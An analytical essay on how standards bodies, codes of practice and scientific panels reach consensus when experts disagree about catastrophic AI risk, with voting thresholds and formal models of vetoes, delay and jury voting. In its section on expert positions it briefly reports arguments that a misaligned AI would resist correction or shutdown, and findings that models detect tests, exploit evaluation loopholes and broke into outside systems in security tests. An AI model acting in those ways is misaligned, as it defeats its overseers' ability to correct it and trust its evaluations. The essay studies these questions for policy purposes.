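# Consensus rulemaking when experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk

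## Consensus procedures and the dispute over catastrophic AI risk

In consensus rulemaking, the affected parties or their representatives work on a text until no important party still objects. Engineers have set standards for plugs, screw threads and electrical safety this way for more than a century. In the past decade, the same sort of committee has also worked on artificial intelligence. Governments have also set up groups to draft codes of practice and panels of scientists to report on what researchers know.

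Members of these bodies disagree about the catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI means models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and catastrophic risk means the possibility of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Some members think such a catastrophe is likely enough to write rules against now. Others find it far-fetched, or think that discussing it draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. This disagreement is unusual for a rulemaking body, because members rarely doubt that the hazard they are regulating exists.

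### What counts as consensus

The usual definition of consensus comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share. The current *Directives, Part 1*, their rulebook for committee work, repeats it (ISO/IEC, 2026). Consensus is general agreement, which need not be unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

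To qualify as sustained opposition, an objection must be raised at minuted meetings, conflict with the committee's consensus, and be maintained by an important part of the interest concerned. The committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as important, and much depends on that decision. If the leaders find that the objection does not qualify, they record it in the minutes and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", so it does not let one participant or bloc stop a decision. The objector can appeal.

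When one member insists that a draft standard address loss of control, the chair can treat that member as a lone voice or as an important interest. The Directives leave that decision to the chair's judgement.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that writes the internet's protocols, has no formal membership and so no defined set of voters. It decides by "rough consensus" instead. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explained that a working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Once the group has understood an objection, weighed it and found a reason to go ahead anyway, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. The number of people on each side does not decide the outcome. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred participants back a protocol and a few warn that it will congest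 the network; the group lacks even rough consensus because nobody has answered the warning. In another, a handful of active engineers have answered an objection, and the chair may still find rough consensus in their favour after the objector recruits a hundred colleagues who repeat it and add nothing. An objection still needs an answer if the objector gives up from exhaustion, or drops it in exchange for someone else dropping another, because the technical problem remains. Resnick was describing an ideal. He complained that IETF practice had drifted towards voting, and his document did not change any rules.

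The IETF's old slogan pairs rough consensus with "running code". Engineers who disagree about a protocol can build it and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test whether a future AI system would escape its operators, so the group has only arguments and laboratory results to go on, and the outcome depends largely on what the chair accepts as an answer to an objection. If the chair accepts "there is no evidence of this yet", the member who fears a catastrophe will lose nearly every time, but if the chair doesn't, the objection can stay open for years.

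### The ballots

Standards bodies back up the chair's judgement with votes that do not test for sustained opposition. In ISO and IEC, the voters are national standards bodies, and those that have committed to participating actively in a committee are its P-members. A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must promise experts. The finished text goes to a twelve-week vote as an enquiry draft and then, unless it passed without technical changes, to a six-week vote as a final draft. Each time, it needs two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

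Which of the two limits is stricter depends on who votes. If 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, the two-thirds rule allows ten votes against but the quarter rule allows only seven, so eight countries can block the draft. If 20 other national bodies also vote, all in favour, the quarter rule allows twelve votes against but the two-thirds rule still allows only ten, so blocking the draft takes eleven P-members. In both cases blocking a draft takes a coalition of countries, and companies, charities and concerned scientists have no vote.

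The European thresholds are different. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a standard passes in CEN, the general European standards body, with 55 per cent of the votes cast if the countries in favour have 65 per cent of the population of all voting countries. CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of weighted votes. A joint committee uses the rules of whichever organisation leads the item.

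When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the EU's AI Act, CEN's *Voting policy* has staff count the votes of all members and, separately, those of the "blue-type" members, essentially the national bodies inside the EU's single market. If the blue-type count is positive, the standard passes even if the full count is negative. If only the full count is positive, a technical board takes up the matter, and its blue-type members make the final decision. The blue-type count can therefore hold up a requested standard that the full membership has approved, whereas for an ordinary standard it can only rescue a text that has failed.

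Two of these rules matter in a dispute about catastrophic risk. First, under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance, national members should reflect the balance of opinion among interested parties at home, and abstain if those parties cannot reach consensus. Abstentions do not count, so the most divided countries leave the decision to the least divided. Second, ISO requires technical comments with a no vote, so a national body that votes no because it thinks a risk morally intolerable has to present its objection as a defect in the text. If its comments are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary takes the matter up with it, and an unresolved case goes to the technical management board.

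The default outcome, meaning what happens when a body fails to agree, also matters. ISO and IEC may revise the draft, cancel the project or publish a lesser document called a Technical Specification. CEN and CENELEC can do much the same, and they allow competing specifications on one subject. But their national members also accept "standstill", a duty not to publish conflicting national standards while European work is under way. After a failed vote, the technical board decides whether to lift standstill. Until the board lifts it, a block at European level can leave a field with no European standard and no new national one.

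### Standards bodies, codes and panels

Following a standard is formally voluntary, but European law gives some standards more weight. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) provides for harmonised standards, which the Commission requests in support of a law. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers can show compliance by other means, but few would because it is harder, so a vote among national standards bodies can come close to settling what a law means in practice.

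A multi-stakeholder code is a set of commitments that companies, civil society, academics and officials help to draft. The leading example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety for the most capable models. The European Commission counts over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in an account updated in July 2026, though its press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) put the number of stakeholders at over 1,000. Participants did not vote on the text. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted it, and participants could speak in working groups or send written comments within two weeks. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the result was adequate. The Code adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, but signing it gives providers a simple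 way to show compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

A scientific panel reports the state of knowledge and makes no rules. The main example for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", had full discretion over the content, and recommended no policy. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report, although according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor.

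| | Standards body | Multi-stakeholder code (EU Code of Practice) | Scientific panel (*International AI Safety Report*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A technical standard | Commitments for companies to sign | An account of the evidence |
| Who sits on it | National delegations and their experts | Companies, civil society, academics, officials | Scientists, some with a government's nomination |
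| Who decides | The chair judges consensus, then countries vote | Appointed experts draft, authorities assess | The chair and the writers |
| Who can block | In ISO, more than a quarter of all votes or more than a third of P-members' votes; in CEN, 45 per cent of votes or 35 per cent of population, a little more in each case | No participant; authorities can reject the text and firms can decline to sign | No adviser or reviewer |
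| Legal force | Voluntary, but a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity | Voluntary, but a route to showing compliance | None |

The word "consensus" means different things on the left and right of this table. In a standards committee, it means that members are willing to accept a decision, so a delegate may think a clause pointless and still not oppose it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, uses it to mean general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence gathered over time. Bommasani argues that the *International AI Safety Report* synthesises evidence without forming a consensus in this sense, and that no established process for forming one on AI policy existed at the time of writing. The contributors to the report's first edition would probably have agreed, since Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*,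 and the other experts declared that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

### The main positions

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most senior researchers in the field, hold that catastrophic risk is serious and near enough to act on. They broadly argue that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own and outperform people at most tasks, but that nobody knows how to specify a goal that captures everything people care about. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, even without malice, because either would keep it from reaching that goal. Russell has argued this for years. Hinton adds that digital systems, unlike people, can pass on what they learn by copying it, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one.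 In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. In October of that year all three signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

The evidence for this position is indirect. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, either of which could hide dangerous capabilities from developers. In 2026, after that judgement, AI agents broke into real outside systems during security tests.

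Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" in the title of a long 2025 essay. They mean that its effects depend on how people adopt it, and that adoption takes decades, above all where mistakes can kill people. They don't consider AI trivial, since they count electricity as a normal technology too. In their view, an invention gives nobody power over the world until organisations have rebuilt their work around it, and along the way organisations can keep control by familiar means such as audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks of many kinds. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power and leave society more brittle. Their argument is weakest on the speed of adoption.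 Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up general-purpose AI faster than earlier technologies such as the personal computer, though very unevenly between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that trying a chatbot is very different from letting it run a power grid.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks the catastrophe scenarios are implausible with present methods. In his view, large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, and making them bigger will not bring them to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that engineers will build objectives and guardrails into future systems and improve them step by step, as they did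 with jet engines. Progress in mathematics has weakened his claim about capability. Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and models have gone much further since. His claim about motives and guardrails does not depend on the one about capability, so mathematical results cannot refute it.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender object to the focus on catastrophic AI risk itself. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that stories of doom share a premise with the sales pitch for AI, that the technology is immensely powerful, and that they draw attention from surveillance, badly paid data work, the taking of writers' and artists' work, and unfair automated decisions. A change in the *International AI Safety Report* lends this argument some support.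 The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", left those subjects out, and referred readers to a new United Nations panel for broader concerns. This shows that one body did not have room for everything on its agenda. Whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms across governments as a whole is an empirical question that a change of scope in one document cannot answer.

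People from different camps have contributed to the report. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were all senior advisers to both editions, and Kapoor helped write both. LeCun, Gebru and Bender are not on the 2025 list of contributors, though Meta, then LeCun's employer, was one of the companies that reviewed the draft.

### Probability, values and the burden of proof

The dispute is partly about probability. LeCun and Hinton expect different outcomes, and evidence could in principle bring their views closer. In surveys, experts' probability estimates vary very widely.

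The dispute is partly about values. Two people may give the same odds of catastrophe and still disagree about how much weight the death of billions should have against present injustices, or how much the interests of future generations should count. Gebru and Bender's objection is partly about whose suffering comes first, which more data on what models can do would not settle.

The dispute is also partly about the burden of proof, or who must show what before a rule takes effect or a product is released. Suppose two committee members both put the chance of losing control of AI within twenty years at one in a hundred, and both think it would be the worst event in history. One believes developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as nuclear plant operators must, while the other believes regulators should have to demonstrate danger before imposing costs. They would vote against each other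 on every draft, even if a new study moved both their estimates to two in a hundred.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A consensus procedure favors one side of this dilemma, usually without anyone choosing it. In a standards committee, failure to agree means no new standard, so the burden falls on whoever wants the safeguard. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 reverses the default by ruling out superintelligence unless there is agreement, which puts the burden on whoever wants to build it.

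The three kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse in a meeting, and rules that ask for technical reasons add to the confusion because delegates then put their objections in technical terms. A delegate who thinks the burden of proof lies with the other side is likely to say that the evidence is insufficient, which sounds like a claim about probability. The committee may then spend months on evidence that would never have changed that delegate's mind.

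### Why "speculative" is a contested word

In the plainest sense, a risk is speculative if nothing on the feared scale has happened before, so any estimate must rest on argument, experiment and extrapolation. Loss of control fits this description, and people who worry about it can accept that. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from "modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions, and theoretical analysis".

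Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a two per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's orbit, which better measurements soon resolved. The uncertainty about nuclear war, by contrast, is about how events will unfold, and no measurement can resolve it. They consider catastrophe from a misaligned AI, one whose goals depart from what its makers intended, speculative in the same way as the asteroid impact, and they see this as a reason to fund research before adopting drastic policies. Someone who shares Russell's view can accept the definition but reject the conclusion, because companies keep building AI while researchers study the risk, whereas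 astronomers can track an asteroid from a safe distance.

"Speculative" has a third use in ordinary speech, where calling a risk speculative often means that serious people need not bother with it. A full-scale nuclear war has no precedent either, yet nobody leaves it off a list of dangers for that reason. The label also hides how much the evidence varies between steps in the argument. Researchers have observed models that recognise tests, but not a system that nobody can switch off. A delegate who wants the subject out of a draft will call it speculative because of the last step. A delegate who wants it in will point to the first step and call the risk "emerging", the word Bengio and colleagues chose on their title page to describe their concerns.

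## Formal models of vetoes and delay

A committee can split over a draft even if all its members reason in the same way. Suppose each member backs a safety measure when

r × p × H > c

Here p is the member's own probability of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of the risk the measure removes, and c is the measure's cost. The left side is the harm the member expects the measure to prevent.

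For illustration, let H be 1,000 and r be 0.5. A member who puts p at 0.1 per cent accepts costs up to 0.5, and one who puts it at 10 per cent accepts costs up to 50. Both want a rule that costs less than 0.5 and reject one that costs more than 50, but they disagree about any rule with a cost in between.

Each member's vote depends only on the probability they assign to a catastrophe multiplied by the harm they think it would cause. A member who puts the probability at 1 per cent votes the same way as one who puts it at 10 per cent but thinks the harm would be a tenth as great. The chair therefore can't tell from the votes whether members disagree about probabilities or about values.

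In a committee of nine, four members might put the probability at 10 per cent, one at 4 per cent, one at 1 per cent and three at 0.1 per cent, which makes their cost limits 50, 20, 5 and 0.5. Under simple majority, the four most worried members need one more vote, and the member at 4 per cent will provide it for any measure that costs less than 20. A two-thirds rule also requires the vote of the member at 1 per cent, which lowers the limit to 5. Unanimity lowers it to 0.5. With the same estimates, the limit under unanimity is therefore a fortieth of the limit under simple majority.

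### When the default changes

So far, failure to agree has meant no rule. Suppose instead that the government promises to impose its own strict rule if the committee fails to agree. The strict rule removes half the risk and costs 30. The committee is considering a light draft that removes a fifth of the risk and costs 4. Each figure below is r × p × H minus c, so having no rule scores zero.

| Member's estimate | Members | Light draft | Government's rule | Compromise (removes two-fifths, costs 15) |
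|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | +16 | +20 | +25 |
| 4% | 1 | +4 | −10 | +1 |
| 1% | 1 | −2 | −25 | −11 |
| 0.1% | 3 | −3.8 | −29.5 | −14.6 |

If the alternative is no rule, the four most worried members and the one at 4 per cent support the light draft. Their five votes are enough for a simple majority, but the doubters can block the draft under a two-thirds or unanimity rule. If the alternative is the government's strict rule, the doubters support the light draft because they consider the strict rule much worse. The four at 10 per cent now prefer that the talks fail, since the strict rule is worth 20 to them and the light draft only 16, and they can block the draft under a two-thirds or unanimity rule. Changing the alternative therefore moves the veto from the doubters to the most worried members, even though the voting rule and everyone's estimates stay the same.

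The doubters can avoid the government's rule by offering a stronger draft. All nine members prefer the compromise in the last column to the government's rule, including three who think the compromise costs almost forty times what it is worth. If the default had been no rule, those three would have rejected any draft that cost more than 0.4 for the same reduction in risk.

This works only if the doubters believe the threat. A member who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent loses 14.6 under the compromise and 29.5 under the strict rule, so should accept the compromise only if the government is at least about 50 per cent likely to act. The EU has a similar fallback for its Code of Practice, since the Commission may set common rules if a code fails. A company that expects the authorities to hesitate has much less reason to compromise.

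The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on comparisons like these in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The outcomes that all the veto players prefer to the status quo form its "winset", and if the winset is empty, nothing changes. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it.

A new member's position matters more than the number of members. Suppose the committee of nine decides by unanimity, the default is no rule, and the proposed measures halve the risk. Adding a tenth member who puts the risk at 1 per cent makes no difference, because the three members at 0.1 per cent already refuse everything the newcomer would refuse. A tenth member at 0.01 per cent would cut the limit from 0.5 to 0.05. In Tsebelis's terms, the chair of a standards committee removes one possible veto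 player by finding that an objector is not an important interest.

### What a veto costs

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), treats the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. The first is the cost that other people's decisions impose on someone who did not agree to them. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group, falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that hurts them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who must agree. A rational person chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.

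The second curve is fairly flat at first and then climbs steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, the others can ignore a member who asks too much for a vote, because they can find that vote elsewhere. Under unanimity they need every member's vote, and Buchanan and Tullock concluded that this would reward the stubborn and apparently unreasonable. Their example of a slightly relaxed rule comes from some American towns, where owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property could block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from the owners of the other 80 per cent is far easier than getting it from everybody, because no single owner can hold up the deal.

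They thought that different subjects call for different rules. If a collective decision could severely harm someone, for example by changing established property rights, that person may insist on near-unanimity and accept the slow bargaining that comes with it. An AI company facing a costly safety rule could make the same argument.

A member who fears a catastrophe would answer that the severe damage comes from having no rule. At 10 per cent and H = 1,000, that member expects a loss of 100 from inaction, and a right to veto new rules does nothing to reduce it. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, allows for such a loss, since failing to act leaves a cost in place if joint action would have removed a harm. Buchanan and Tullock also counted bargains that are never made as a cost of decision-making, which is why they thought those costs could approach infinity in large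 groups. But their theory can't settle which rule an AI committee should have. It applies to people who choose a rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on, and most members of an AI committee already know this when it first meets.

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, the chapter on bargaining, makes a more practical suggestion, which is to bargain in small steps. Two people trade apples for coconuts, and each hides how much he wants the other's goods. Both have a lot to gain from bluffing if they have to settle the whole exchange at once. If they trade a few at a time, each deal uses up part of the possible gain, so by the end there is little left to bluff for. A committee can do something similar by settling a draft clause by clause. This probably works better for test methods and reporting forms than for whether loss of control belongs in the scope at all, which is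 hard to divide.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

Standards committees often get stuck between two proposals, each with a sponsor who gains if it wins. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled this as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. Each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's, and the two can't pay each other or compromise. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor gets W × q and the rival gets L × q, with W larger than L. Farrell and Simcoe measured vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, which is zero if the sponsors don't care whose proposal wins and 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

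A sponsor who holds out for one more day delays whatever would come from conceding, which depends on the rival's proposal. But the rival may concede that day, which is worth more to a sponsor with a better proposal. Sponsors of weak proposals therefore give up first, and the better proposal wins without any judge having to assess either of them. The time this takes grows in proportion to v.

If quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, their formula implies that the sponsor of a proposal of quality q concedes once delay has cut the value of a deal to a fraction (1 − q²)^v of its initial value. With v = 1, the sponsor of a proposal of quality 0.5 concedes after delay has destroyed 25 per cent of the value. If the two proposals have qualities of 0.9 and 0.95, the sponsor of the weaker one concedes only after 81 per cent has gone, even though the choice between them hardly matters.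 With v = 0.1, the same contest destroys about 15 per cent.

Delay therefore improves the choice up to a point, which Farrell and Simcoe calculated. If q is the quality of the weakest proposal that could still be in the contest, waiting longer is worthwhile while the average quality of all proposals at least that good exceeds (1 + v) × q. Early on, the contest weeds out bad proposals, and the average is well above q. There is less to learn once the remaining proposals are all decent. If qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, waiting stops being worthwhile at q = 1/(1 + 2v), which is one-third for v = 1 and five-sixths for v = 0.1. At that point, a neutral person who knows nothing about the proposals should toss a coin to choose between them.

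Even when sponsors expect the coin toss, those with proposals below the cut-off concede early, because they would rather lose to a proposal that is probably better than win with a poor one. The neutral person could be a committee member with no stake and a deciding vote, or a government agency that will choose by a certain date but accept the industry's recommendation if it arrives in time. Meeting more often is unlikely to help much if the committee is mostly bargaining, since the sponsors will just hold out through more meetings. Standardising early, before companies have products and patents to defend, may help, though the committee then knows less about what it is choosing. In Simcoe's separate data on internet standards, vested interest also goes with slower decisions.

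These results depend on both sponsors preferring either proposal to no standard, as they do for plugs and wireless protocols. In the dispute about catastrophic risk, the doubters often prefer no rule. When they do, delay gives them the outcome they want, so they have no reason to concede, however weak their case, and the contest no longer selects for quality. The worried members lose by waiting, because in their view the danger is growing while the committee talks. Farrell and Simcoe warned that even ordinary standard setting rewards willingness to wait, which can favour large firms that need a standard less than small ones do.

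A credible deadline partly repairs this. If the doubters expect a strict government rule on a known date, they have something to lose by waiting and should start making offers. But the nine-member example shows that the worried side may then prefer to wait instead.

### Votes as evidence

The models described so far take each member's view as fixed. But a committee should also pool what its members know, and the voting rule affects how well it does that. One might expect a unanimity rule to make a committee cautious. For example, a jury that must agree unanimously to convict might be expected to convict fewer innocent people, even if it also lets more guilty people go.

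Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimous verdict can be much weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Suppose a juror's own impression is that the defendant is innocent. Under unanimity, this juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen signs of guilt, and their combined evidence outweighs one contrary impression, so the juror should vote to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, the votes no longer reflect what the jurors saw.

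The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror's impression is right 70 per cent of the time, and jurors regard both errors as equally bad. In equilibrium, a juror on a three-person jury who has an impression of innocence votes to convict 31 per cent of the time. On a six-person jury it is 65 per cent. The error rates follow from that:

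| Jury and votes needed to convict | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, two votes | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Three jurors, all three | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| Six jurors, four votes | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| Six jurors, all six | 18.6% | 48.5% |

With six jurors, unanimity makes both convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one more likely. Surprisingly, a unanimous jury of six is also more likely to convict an innocent person than a unanimous jury of three. In a standards committee, adopting a safeguard corresponds to conviction, so the two errors are imposing a useless safeguard and failing to adopt a necessary one.

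Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of juries. A jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. He showed that either feature can make honest voting rational again, at least if the jurors want similar things.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. The researchers replaced guilt and innocence with two jars of coloured balls, one with seven red and three blue, the other with three red and seven blue. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. The researchers varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether the group held a non-binding straw poll first.

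Without the straw poll, participants voted strategically. Under unanimity, those whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three, close to the predicted 31 per cent, and about 48 per cent of the time in groups of six, well below the predicted 65 per cent. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

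The shortfall in the larger groups explains part of this. If 48 per cent rather than 65 per cent of such jurors vote to convict, a six-person jury wrongly convicts about 6.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 7 per cent for a four-vote majority. Under unanimity, a single careless vote to acquit also blocks a conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. People do vote strategically, but the alarming conclusion about innocent defendants depends on their doing so almost perfectly.

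Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found strategic voting even when participants were not given stated probabilities. In this respect, their experiment is closer to conditions outside a laboratory, where nobody tells people that their evidence is right seven times in ten. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that groups behaved differently when members voted one after another than when they all voted at once.

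### What free discussion changed

A straw poll allows very little discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let participants exchange messages freely before voting. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, and varied whether group members had shared or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank considerably and groups made better decisions under every rule. Participants mostly wrote to the whole group and told the truth about what they had seen.

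*Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018) reports experiments in which committees had to agree unanimously on how to divide a sum of money. Letting members talk eliminated the waste that occurred when they couldn't. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to require broad agreement. It models a committee that keeps gathering evidence until enough members are ready to vote for one option. In the model, impatient members can cut this short more easily under majority rule, so rules that require broader agreement lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

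This is encouraging for standards committees, which talk a lot, but it may not carry over to catastrophic risk. In the jar experiments, every participant knew that there was a right answer, that the experimenter would pay for it, and that a colleague's ball was as informative as their own. A committee member who thinks loss of control is a fantasy treats a worried colleague's vote as evidence only of what that colleague believes. This also weakens the result about unanimity, because such a member has no reason to think "if everyone else sees a danger, there probably is one" and vote yes against their own judgement.

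### Why honest people can go on disagreeing

A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that this sort of standoff should not last. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) considers two people who start from the same probabilities and revise them correctly as they learn different things. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal, even if the two people never share their evidence.

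In the jar example, two people both start with a 50 per cent probability that the jar is the mostly red one. One sees a red ball and announces 70 per cent, and the other sees a blue ball and announces 30 per cent. Each can now infer what the other saw, and both return to 50 per cent. Harder cases may take several rounds of announcements, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that people who fit Aumann's description eventually converge.

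AI experts have announced their estimates to each other for years without converging. The shared starting point is the assumption that most clearly fails. With the jars, the experimenter supplies that starting point. With house fires or car accidents, long records pull people towards similar ones. Loss of control over AI has no such record, so one expert starts from the history of technology, in which predictions of doom have usually been wrong, and another starts from the history of weaker parties who met stronger ones.

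Updating on the same evidence does not close such a gap. Suppose one member starts at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, and both accept that a new finding is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first member moves to about 36 per cent and the second to about 0.5 per cent, and neither has made a mistake. In the support condition with H = 1,000 and r = 0.5, their limits rise from 50 and 0.5 to about 179 and 2.5. They can now agree on measures about five times as expensive as before, which is enough to make new evidence worth having. But their limits remain far apart, and real members would probably also dispute whether the finding deserved a factor of five.

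Aumann's theorem also assumes that the two people know each other's true estimates. This is doubtful in a negotiation, where a delegate gains by announcing a low estimate if they want a weak rule, or a high one if they want a strong rule. Other delegates know this and discount what they hear.

### What the models leave out

In the nine-member example, people vote once and never meet again, but real delegates often sit together for years and on several committees. They may give way because someone who blocks a draft today may need the others' votes later, or because a company known for blocking safety rules may attract a harsher law. But reputation can also make a delegate more stubborn, since a campaigner who gives way may lose supporters at home. Farrell and Simcoe doubted that delegates can easily trade support on one issue for support on another, because nobody can make a member keep the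 promise later.

The example also takes the drafts as given, but whoever writes them has a good deal of power. In the earlier case where the government will impose its strict rule if talks fail, a committee deciding by simple majority would choose the light draft over the government's rule by five votes to four, and the compromise over the government's rule by nine to none. A chair who puts only one of these drafts to the vote therefore decides whether the rule costs 4 or 15.

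Members may also not be independent. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts where an outside interest may have captured the judges. Unanimity is then a warning sign, because captured judges following instructions look the same as honest judges who agree. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant when all the judges wanted to convict. A standards committee filled mostly by one industry raises the same suspicion when nobody objects.

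Finally, members can leave, though Buchanan and Tullock assumed for simplicity that they could not. Walking out is fairly common in technical standards. Farrell and Simcoe mention a committee on ultra-wideband wireless that disbanded after three years because its two factions, each with its own consortium, would not compromise. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that instead of negotiating in a committee, companies can let buyers decide, follow a dominant firm, or use converters that make rival products work together.

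Those alternatives solve compatibility problems but not safety problems, because a developer that leaves an AI committee can go on creating risk for everyone who stayed. If the committee needs that developer to follow the rule, it has to write one the developer will accept. In the example, a developer that estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent and is free to leave can hold the limit at 0.5, even if the committee decides by simple majority.

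## What makes a consensus legitimate

People who never joined a committee may still have to live with its decisions. The committee can justify a rule to them by arguing that those affected took part, that the procedure was fair or that the rule works. A scientific panel can also argue that experts who agree are probably right. All of these claims are harder to defend when the members disagree about whether the hazard exists.

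### Participation, results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asked what could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision they would not have chosen. He took two answers from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government by the people has "input" legitimacy because its decisions express the preferences of those who must obey them, and government for the people has "output" legitimacy because its decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone. Consensus has very strong input legitimacy, since people who have consented to a decision have little reason to object to it. Its output legitimacy is weak because, when preferences conflict, the search for agreement may rule out every effective solution.

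Majority rule avoids the deadlock, but Scharpf thought it needed more justification than people usually assume. An outvoted minority has a reason to obey only if it trusts the majority to care about its welfare, and that trust depends on a shared identity. *Problem solving effectiveness and democratic accountability in the EU* (2006) applies this to Europe. Some problems are too big for any one member state, and consensus on a European solution is unlikely, but switching to majority decisions would not be legitimate. A worldwide AI committee has even less shared identity to rely on.

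Consent also binds only those who gave it. Scharpf worried about decisions in one country that hurt people in another, such as German interest rates that put French workers out of a job. With catastrophic AI risk, who is affected depends on the fact in dispute, so a committee that decides who should take part has already leaned towards one answer. Everyone alive has a stake if the worried members are right, and so do people not yet born. If the doubters are right, the rule mainly affects the developers who pay for it and the customers who wait longer for products.

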